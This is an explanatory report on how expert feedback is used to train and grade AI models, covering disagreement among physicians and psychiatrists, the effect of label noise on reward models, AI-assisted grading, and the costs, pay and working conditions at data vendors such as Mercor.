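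Gaps like this are common. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 selected AI tests covered at least one task in only 208 of 923 American occupations. Mercor sells expert data and chose the tests itself, so the true coverage is probably higher. In logistics, the gap may have grown because scores are easy to compute, which lets researchers publish results without recruiting any dispatchers.

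The two hypotheses about expert feedback therefore remain largely untested in the part of logistics where they differ most. Solver rewards teach a model to handle the rules it is given, but no one has measured whether general preference tuning helps it notice rules it isn't given. A first study could be as small as the one on Novartis's chemists, with a few dozen dispatchers choosing between pairs of routes. A short reason for each choice would help to distinguish practical obstacles, such as a blocked loading bay, from personal preferences, such as a favourite café. Carriers already have far larger records of drivers' decisions, but these are much more informative if they include both the suggested route and the one the driver took.

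## How often do experts disagree, and what does that do to training?

Two dispatchers who know the same town may still pick different routes, and a developer who trains a model on their choices has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Collecting more labels will outweigh a mistake by one dispatcher, but if the two have different ideas of a good route, it will only show how many dispatchers hold each idea. The same problem arises with doctors, lawyers and chemists, and medicine has the most data on it.

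### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

The makers of HealthBench asked physicians to grade models' answers, partly to see how well an LLM judge could do the same job. For each case, a physician read a conversation and a model's answer and decided whether the answer met one criterion. The 186 physicians made 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

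The physicians agreed on the other 77.5% of cases, but they said yes 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at random that often would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36, close to the Novartis chemists' kappa when choosing between molecules.

To find the sources of the variation, Borgohain and Mariathas then scored each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and fitted a statistical model that gives each physician a general leniency and each criterion a general difficulty. Leniency accounts for 2.4% of the variation in the judgements and difficulty for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case.

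They mostly treat that 81.8% as disagreement, which overstates it. Even if physicians agreed about everything, some answers would meet a criterion and others would fail it, and the statistical model would include that variation in the remainder. Kappa can roughly separate disagreement from these real differences between answers. A kappa of 0.36 means two physicians share about 36% of the variation in their judgements. The difficulty of the criteria explains 16 points of this, which leaves about 20 points for real differences that both physicians saw between answers. By this estimate, disagreement over particular cases makes up about 62 of the 81.8 points, which is still most of the variation.

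Very little predicts where physicians will disagree. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and physicians who judged cases in their own specialty disagreed as often as the rest, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician judged.

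Missing information did make a difference. For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question contained:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is unclear | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are 13.2 to 86.8 in the first row and 28 to 72 in the last, so missing or unclear information multiplies them by about 2.55. Real medical uncertainty has no visible effect on disagreement. This makes sense in the case of the parent who writes that a two-year-old has a fever. If the message doesn't mention whether the child is drinking, one paediatrician may picture a lively toddler and another a limp one, and they will want different answers. When the medicine itself is unsettled, both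 paediatricians presumably know that and can agree that a good answer should include that uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Their practical effect could be larger than that suggests. If the questions in the last row had produced disagreement only 13.2% of the time, the rate for all 8,526 cases would have been 13% instead of 19%, a fall of almost a third. This estimate is optimistic because questions with missing information may also be harder in other ways.

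Doctors disagree outside AI testing too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached the expected diagnosis for 75.3% of breast biopsies, but only 48% of those with borderline changes. In another study, pathologists who reviewed the same borderline slide twice repeated their own diagnosis 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement in HealthBench may therefore come from physicians who would have given a different verdict on another day. No physician judged the same case twice, so that share can't be measured from the data.

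### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement about mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after practising with the scales together in a 90-minute session.

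The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between the raters or chance. A value of 1 means the psychiatrists gave identical scores, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The values ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, which is how clearly the answer states the limits of what an AI can do.

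Like kappa, this measure falls when the answers being rated are similar in quality. If four capable models write mostly acceptable answers, small differences between raters will outweigh the differences between answers. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores, so the low correlations don't mean that they were usually far apart.

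Experts A and C often disagreed when scoring answers on boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, C explained that to score high, an answer had to include an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

In the interviews, the experts also differed more broadly. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C stressed culture and social circumstances, which the model can't see. B also said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer and may each imagine a different person. This is consistent with the effect of missing information in HealthBench.

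Experts disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean, and least about answers on ADHD, at 0.46. Jafari and colleagues emphasize that experts diverge most where the stakes are highest. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

Three raters are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists can hold firmly different standards, but too few to show how common each standard is, or whether C's reflects a school of thought or is C's alone. All three trained in the United States. They explained their ratings after they had finished, so some of the reasons they gave may be more orderly than their thinking was at the time.

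More raters would make the average more stable. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the overall correlation of 0.269, it would take nine psychiatrists per answer to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is conventionally considered excellent. For boundaries, it would take 32. Their ratings would give a precise estimate of what psychiatrists think on average about reminders that the user is talking to an AI, but would not settle whether A or C is right.

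Experts agree much more when they describe what an answer does than when they judge whether it does enough. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters tracked how far models had recognized that a user was delusional, and their intraclass correlation was 0.82. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies offering emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsing what the user thinks. A and C would surely agree on whether a reply contains the words "I'm an AI". A rubric limited to this question would raise their agreement, as written criteria did for the professionals who worked on ProfBench, but someone would still have to decide how many points the reminder is worth.

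### Experts whose scores resist explanation

It might help to ask experts for their standards in advance and give those to the model. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, who had all scored business proposals based on patents. These experts described their backgrounds and wrote down how they assigned scores. Lin and colleagues then adapted a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict each expert's scores.

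Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suspect that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or that the criteria, collected after the scoring, were partly rationalizations. The method may also have contributed, because they inserted the criteria with a technique designed for changing facts inside a model. A larger model that simply read the criteria might have used them better.

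The experts also changed their minds. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores were compared, and there could have been as few as eight, since the percentages are all multiples of an eighth. Still, a model that perfectly reproduced the experts' old scores would have matched fewer than half of their new ones.

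### What 70% agreement implies

Studies repeatedly find that experts choosing between two answers agree around 70% of the time. That was the rate among ClinAlign's physicians and among the professionals who graded GDPval for Patwardhan and colleagues. Shah and colleagues found similar agreement when clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same case. The rubrics' rankings of the same ten AI-written notes had a median Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.57, which means that two clinicians' rubrics typically put a given pair of notes in the same order 70 to 80% of the time.

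GDPval's graders could prefer the model's work, prefer the professional's, or call a tie, and its agreement figure counts a tie against a preference as half an agreement. OpenAI did not correct the figure for chance because it considered the usual statistics a poor fit for ordered scores. But Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends it when criticizing InstructGPT's agreement rates on similar grounds.

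Some simple arithmetic shows what 70% could mean for training. Suppose every case has one right answer out of two, and each expert gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If agreement is 0.70, then e(1 − e) is 0.15 and e is about 0.18. Each expert is wrong on 18% of cases. The same calculation for other rates gives:

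| Two experts agree | Each expert is wrong | A perfect model matches one expert | A majority of three is right | Labels needed, compared with error-free ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 99% | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 11% | 89% | 96% | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 18% | 82% | 91% | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 28% | 72% | 81% | 5 times |

The last column reflects how wrong labels cancel right ones. At 70% agreement, about 82 of every 100 labels are right and 18 are wrong, so the net signal is about 0.63 times as strong as it would be without errors. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same precision takes roughly 1 / 0.63² = 2.5 times as many labels. Dividing 1 by kappa, which is 0.40 here, gives the same answer.

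A developer with a fixed number of expert hours can collect three opinions on each case or one opinion on three times as many cases. The majority of three opinions is a more reliable label, so training needs only about 1.5 times as many cases as it would with error-free labels. But each case takes three opinions, so training needs about 4.4 opinions for every error-free label it would have needed, compared with 2.5 when each case gets one opinion. If new cases are easy to find, single opinions on more cases are better for training. The extra opinions are more useful for a test, where each answer has to be right.

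The table also shows that a model can match experts more often than they match each other. If experts agree with each other 70% of the time, a model that is always correct would match an individual expert 82% of the time. GDPval's automated grader matched the experts 65.7% of the time, which OpenAI describes as within 5% of the agreement between experts. On the same assumptions, the grader is right about 74% of the time and an expert about 82%, which is a somewhat larger gap. A judge that matches experts as often as they match each other, as GPT-4.1 roughly did on HealthBench, is about as likely to be wrong as a single expert.

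Experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a general test when a quarter of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, about the same as guessing, when all were. But *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that the language models tuned on such data can be highly sensitive to noise.

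Both results could be right. If 18% of labels are wrong, a judge picks the better answer 82% of the time even when the difference is obvious, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that to a score difference of 1.5. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly but can no longer show that one is far better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found this pattern when researchers deliberately flipped labels. The reward models' rankings held up well while their confidence changed. Training that relies on the size of score differences may suffer more than a test of rankings would suggest.

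### Three explanations for the same 70%

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that a right answer exists. Experts could also agree 70% of the time for quite different reasons:

| What the experts are like | One expert repeats an earlier verdict | What a majority of three delivers |
|---|---|---|
| All of them slip on 18% of cases | 70% of the time | the right answer 91% of the time |
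| All are certain about 40% of cases and guess on the rest | 70% | the right answer 70% of the time |
| 82% hold one standard and 18% hold another | 100% | the larger group's answer 91% of the time |

In the second row, extra votes add nothing, because nobody knows the answers to the difficult cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. With between five and six ratings per sentence, the majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, so several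 people must have made mistakes on the same sentences.

The third row causes the most trouble for training. A majority vote records the larger group's standard as if it were fact. A reward model does no better, because it learns the same score difference of 1.5 whether 82% of experts hold a preference or each expert gets a plain fact wrong 18% of the time. Reinforcement learning keeps favouring the higher score, so the resulting model hardly ever follows the smaller group's standard, instead of following it 18% of the time.

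Asking the same experts the same questions twice, as Novartis did with its chemists, would help tell these situations apart. Neither HealthBench nor the psychiatrist study included such a check, though a few dozen repeated cases would have cost little.

### Remedies

Majority voting and averaging both work well when experts disagree because of careless mistakes. When the disagreement is lasting, the effect of averaging depends on whether one answer can satisfy both sides. Adding "I'm an AI, not a professional" to a reply would raise the score psychiatrist C gives it and might not lower A's, so a model trained on their average would learn to add it, and neither would have much reason to object. But if one paediatrician wants the feverish child in hospital tonight and another thinks that is wrong, no reply will please both, and a vague compromise might earn the best average score while being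 the least useful to the parent.

Developers can also leave out the disputed cases. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges*, with LLM judges in place of experts. They trained a small model with medical rubrics and scored it on the English part of HealthBench. Averaging two judges gave a score of 0.307, worse than the 0.338 from the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges differed most raised the score to 0.347. It reached 0.364 when they used a different pair of judges and also gave more weight to the more confident one. However, one of those judges also graded the final test, so part of that gain may reflect its scoring tendencies.

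The psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis and suicide, so a developer who left out the cases they disagreed on would remove much of the training on the most dangerous conversations.

Adjudication, in which experts discuss a disputed case until they agree on a verdict, can reveal something one of them overlooked. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), an instructor graded 36 oral exams about as generously as the most lenient of several models. After reading the passages that the stricter models had quoted to justify their deductions, the instructor accepted most of the lower grades. The instructor may have noticed something missed the first time, or may simply have been persuaded. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would help their psychiatrists, because A or C would have to give up a considered position. They did not try it, though, and even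 a discussion that ended without agreement would have shown which differences remain after experts explain their reasons.

Another option is to give more weight to the most competent raters. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that a person may be reliable on one part of a task but not another, while standard methods treat all feedback alike. In HealthBench, a single competence score for each physician would achieve little, since general leniency explains only 2.4% of the variation and removing the outliers changed little. Competence on particular topics might matter more, but measuring it requires cases with known answers. Without them, developers tend to judge competence by agreement with the majority, which makes raters who follow a minority standard look incompetent.

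Jafari and colleagues would rather keep the spread of opinion. They suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, so that a developer can sort the labels by approach and train on the one that suits the product. A crisis line might prefer A's caution, for example. But the results from Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' stated standards may not predict their scores, so sorting experts by how they actually rate a shared set of cases would probably work better. The spread is also useful after deployment. If a third of paediatricians would want to see the child tonight, the reply to the parent can include the fact that doctors differ and the factors that would sway the decision. Developers can also have the most disputed kinds of question sent to a person.

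Of these remedies, supplying missing context seems to offer the most benefit for the effort on medical questions. It means rewriting the case before anyone grades it, for instance by adding that the child is drinking normally, and it doesn't require experts to change their views. But real parents will still send incomplete messages, and a model trained only on complete ones would not learn to ask for what is missing. Some incomplete cases should therefore stay in the training data, with a grading criterion that rewards asking.

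Developers often ask for comparisons because they expect people to agree more about which of two answers is better than about how good each one is. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 computer science students, who rated the answers to 720 prompts separately and also compared them in pairs. Agreement (kappa) was 0.40 for the direct comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the separate ratings, so asking for comparisons barely improved it. The students' comparisons matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, counting ties, which suggests that the two questions measure somewhat different things.

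Comparisons should still help when raters differ mainly in strictness, because a strict psychiatrist and a lenient one may rank the same answers in the same order. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2025) found a similar difference between LLM judges and human experts, who agreed fairly well on how to rank answers for empathy and helpfulness but much less on the scores themselves.

### Can experts grade a model that is better than they are?

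By April 2025, the physicians who worked on HealthBench could no longer improve the best models' answers, but developers still want physicians to judge such answers. Judging answers gets harder as models improve. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

An AI assistant could help experts grade, if they don't simply copy it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones.

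Help from a good model can nevertheless do more good than harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, and their diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse. Pathologists using the AI made the same mistake as the AI in 93 instances. They had also been wrong without it in 81 of these, and had been right without it in only 12.

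In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience grade teaching videos with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's scores and comments reduced their average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. Part of that gain may be circular, because the researcher who set the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues also planted 26 false scores among the AI's, and the raters tended to trust these less. Given one false score and one sound one, they would have trusted the false one less 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

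Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment is the clearest guide to what kind of help works. Their AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. The checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences, about 15% of the total, to people and the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%, even though the people were less accurate than the AI overall.

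The raters' accuracy on those hard sentences depended heavily on what the AI showed them. When they saw its reasoning and verdict, they did much better than unaided raters if the AI was right but worse if it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. This help brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

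The benefit faded as the raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time. The quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An experienced specialist may gain less from such an assistant than these online workers did at first. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise reports two studies in which specially designed assistance gave people no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

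Assistance also doesn't always save time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests mostly regraded the tests themselves and compared the results.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of LLM judges followed the original expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel did. For the quality of diagnostic reasoning, the correlation was 0.66 for the LLM judges and 0.44 for the second panel, which had rescored only 30 cases. This shows that the LLM judges were good at predicting the first experts' scores, but it does not by itself justify replacing experts with LLM judges. If the first experts shared a blind spot, some of the judges' agreement with them would come from reproducing it.

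Experts can check a stronger model's facts if they have the evidence and enough time, but evidence alone can't settle whether its standards are right. A model may know more medicine than a paediatrician, and may even predict her colleagues' verdicts better than she can, but when to send a feverish child to hospital depends partly on how much risk doctors and families are willing to accept. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI on questions of human preference. That authority belongs to people as a group, though, so one paediatrician's label can't settle the question alone.

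## What does expert feedback cost, and who supplies it?

If one paediatrician can't settle when a feverish child should go to hospital, a developer has to pay several of them. The price of one labelled item is roughly

price = (hourly pay × hours per item × number of experts + checking) × markup

A data vendor's markup is what it charges the developer divided by what it pays the experts. Suppose three experts, working separately, each spend half an hour on an item at $100 an hour. The vendor pays them $150 in total and, with a markup of 1.5, charges the developer $225, or $2.25 million for 10,000 items. If a fourth expert spends 15 minutes checking each item at the same rate, the price rises to $262.50 per item.

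The easiest way to cut the cost is to use fewer experts per item. One expert costs $75 per item, though more of the labels will be wrong. If experts agree 70% of the time and err independently, getting as much information as one error-free label would give costs about $190 with single opinions and about $330 with majority votes of three.

### Why ClinAlign paid about $2

ClinAlign's physicians cost $2.16 per question, compared with $225 in the example, which is about 104 times as much. That difference is the product of three factors. The largest is time, since all the work on one question took 5.4 minutes instead of 90, a factor of 16.7. The physicians also earned $24 an hour instead of $100, a factor of 4.2. The $2.16 covers only their pay and leaves out the markup, a factor of 1.5.

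The physicians could work that fast because they chose between existing answers and edited rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted. Writing from scratch takes much longer. With one expert at $100 an hour, a markup of 1.5 and no checking, the formula gives these prices:

| Work | Expert's time | Price of one item |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two short replies | about 3 minutes | $7.50 |
| Write a short rubric | about 15 minutes | $37.50 |
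| Produce a professional document, as in GDPval | 7 hours | $1,050 |
| Create a ProfBench task | 10 to 20 hours | $1,500 to $3,000 |

Even at $170 an hour plus the markup, ClinAlign's 7,034 questions would have cost only about $23 each, or about $161,000 in total. The large laboratories can afford far more. OpenAI has not published what it paid for its physicians' 700,000 reviews or how long the reviews took. If each took five minutes and the physicians earned $170 an hour, their pay would come to about $10 million. That would be a small expense for OpenAI but a very large one for a hospital or a university department.

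### From a job advertisement to a training set

Mercor, founded in 2023, is the best-documented data vendor. It began as a recruitment company and built an AI interviewer that assesses candidates by video in 20 minutes, according to Contrary Research. When AI developers started asking for specialists to produce training data, Mercor switched to supplying those specialists.

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers who supply this feedback for *You Could Be Next*, a report in The Verge and New York Magazine. 科技迷M (2026) published the report in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. Most of the workers used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One of them, Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. She answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer asked her specific questions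 about her CV. Some weeks later she received an offer, which required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

Mercor added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a rubric, a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, which took several hours. Other workers then reviewed the results. Other jobs include grading rubrics, applying them to models' answers, and writing out the reasoning behind an ideal answer so that a model can learn from the steps.

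Developers sometimes want only questions that their models still get wrong. Workers then have to find a weakness in the model before they can write the rubric, and one told Dzieza that this is much harder than it sounds. Better models therefore increase the hours per item in the price formula.

The most elaborate projects imitate whole workplaces. Mercor gives a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants its own email accounts and calendars, and asks them to act out a business activity and produce a hundred or more documents. One exercise concerned an invented mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails. Harvey's legal tests also require folders of similar documents. One worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on such documents for several days in a row.

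### Mercor's customers and its markup

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that others build products on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also make the "general" models used throughout the comparisons with medical and legal tools.

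The $614 million is gross revenue, so it includes the money Mercor then paid its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that about two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. A customer who pays $1.50 therefore buys about $1.00 of an expert's time, which is why the example uses a markup of 1.5.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030. If Mercor reached those margins only by charging more for the same work, with experts' pay unchanged, the $225 item would cost $278 next year and $341 in 2030. But Mercor plans to sell more software. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which builds simulated business applications for AI agents to practise in. Mercor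 could sell the same simulation to many customers after one round of expert work, so its margins could rise without a higher markup on experts' time.

Investors seem to believe in the growth. On 10 November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The round included a sale of employees' shares, so not all of the money goes to the business. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue (a month's sales multiplied by 12) reached $3 billion at the end of October.

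The business still depends on a handful of buyers. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as more AI start-ups and large companies pay to test and train their own models. It already lists Citi as a customer. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers.

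Three other vendors operate on a similar scale. Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million, according to a Reuters report quoted in PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise*. Surge then gained business from Scale's customers, some of whom left after Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, entered the business in January 2025. Fifteen months later, its annualized gross revenue from AI training was nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

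| Vendor | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Handshake, AI training only | nearly $1 billion | annualized from April 2026 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |

The different periods rule out a ranking, but together the figures show that developers spend billions of dollars a year on human judgement.

### Pay by profession

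Recruiters advertise rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A few people earn even more, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

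Ordinary rates are much lower and depend heavily on the vendor. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median hourly rate that each platform advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. The highest and lowest of these medians were:

| Field | Highest | Lowest | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
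| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

At the two medical rates, the $225 item would cost $405 or $83. Rates differ partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to people in the United States, pay for law, medicine and finance together ranges from $24 to $300, a 12.5-fold difference. The mix of jobs must explain part of that, since medicine can include both surgeons and nursing students. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 for all kinds of AI training work, including transcription and simple labelling.

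Physicians' own reports suggest that the higher medical rates are real. On Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, 23 physicians reported earning between $100 and $420 an hour, with a median of $170. A general paediatrician reported $150 an hour from Mercor. At that rate, a three-minute comparison of two replies about a fever would cost $7.50 before the markup. However, the sample is small, and people who earn well may be more inclined to report their pay.

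An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income if the work is irregular. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's average as $110 an hour, but warns that the listings don't show how consistently contractors get paid hours. It also describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour of data work as another contractor earned in a week.

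### Cancelled projects and shrinking time limits

Katya enjoyed her first project, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and then cancelled it. On a later project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers rushed to claim them before they ran out. Almost all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank. Katya's pay fell by $8 an hour when she moved to a harder version of her first project. Managers replaced people who couldn't keep up with new recruits. One screenwriter told Dzieza the work was "the gig economy to the very extreme," as quoted by Longreads.

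The workers who talk to a journalist may be the most dissatisfied ones, but other evidence supports their accounts. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers in general, describes unpaid training, waiting for work, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards.

These conditions can affect the data as well as the people. Raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment became clearly more accurate with practice, so replacing experienced raters loses what they have learned.

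Time limits can also make the vendor's records of hours inaccurate. Mercor tracks hours with a program called Insightful, which monitors everything workers do on their computers and displays a prompt to check that they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Chris, a television writer, feared removal, so he switched it off while he read instructions and whenever he ran over the limit, and finished the task unpaid. His managers would have seen a task completed on time and could reasonably have concluded that the limit was long enough. A developer who budgets from such records will underestimate how long careful work takes.

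A retail specialist coped differently when her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they would fail it. She then had another chatbot check whether the text sounded AI-written and rewrite it if it did.

This is one person's account, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how common the practice is. Data vendors forbid it and defend monitoring software partly as a way to prevent it, and their employees told Dzieza that filtering out AI-written work is a constant battle. The harm depends on what the AI writes. A developer can check that a model fails a question regardless of who wrote the question. But if a chatbot writes the rubric, the developer has paid an expert's rate for AI feedback and may treat it as an independent check on the model.

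Secrecy makes the expert's job harder too. Projects have code names, and managers refer to the customer only as "the client". Workers who learn the client's identity aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Hiding which company's model wrote an answer makes sense, because graders might otherwise favour one company. But it is riskier to hide what the model is for. A paediatrician would want different replies from a model that advises parents than from one that advises emergency doctors. If she has to guess which it is, her labels may disagree with a colleague's for no medical reason, much as missing information led physicians in HealthBench to disagree.

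### Which occupations the tests cover

Mercor's map of AI tests gives a rough idea of where developers direct their attention. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks appears in five or more test questions. By that standard, the 29 tests cover 208 of 923 American occupations but only 924 of 18,797 separate tasks, or about 5%. Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The results for some groups of occupations are:

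| Group | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The low figure for healthcare is misleading, since physicians have given more documented feedback than almost any other profession. Mercor included only tests in which a model carries out a task, not ones in which it answers questions or gives advice, which would presumably exclude HealthBench. The official list also divides healthcare into 89 occupations, many of them small.

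Money largely explains which tasks are tested. Tasks are more likely to be included when the occupation's total wages are high, which makes sense for developers who want to sell models to employers. The tests cover lawyers' work heavily but include very little of the work done by legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect those jobs about as much.

### Are experts scarce?

There is no general shortage of qualified people. Handshake can reach 500,000 people with doctorates and 3 million master's students, according to Sacra, and Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Very few of them do this work at any one time. Dzieza reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, which is 0.6% of five million. Even if that number has since tripled, the share is still below 2%.

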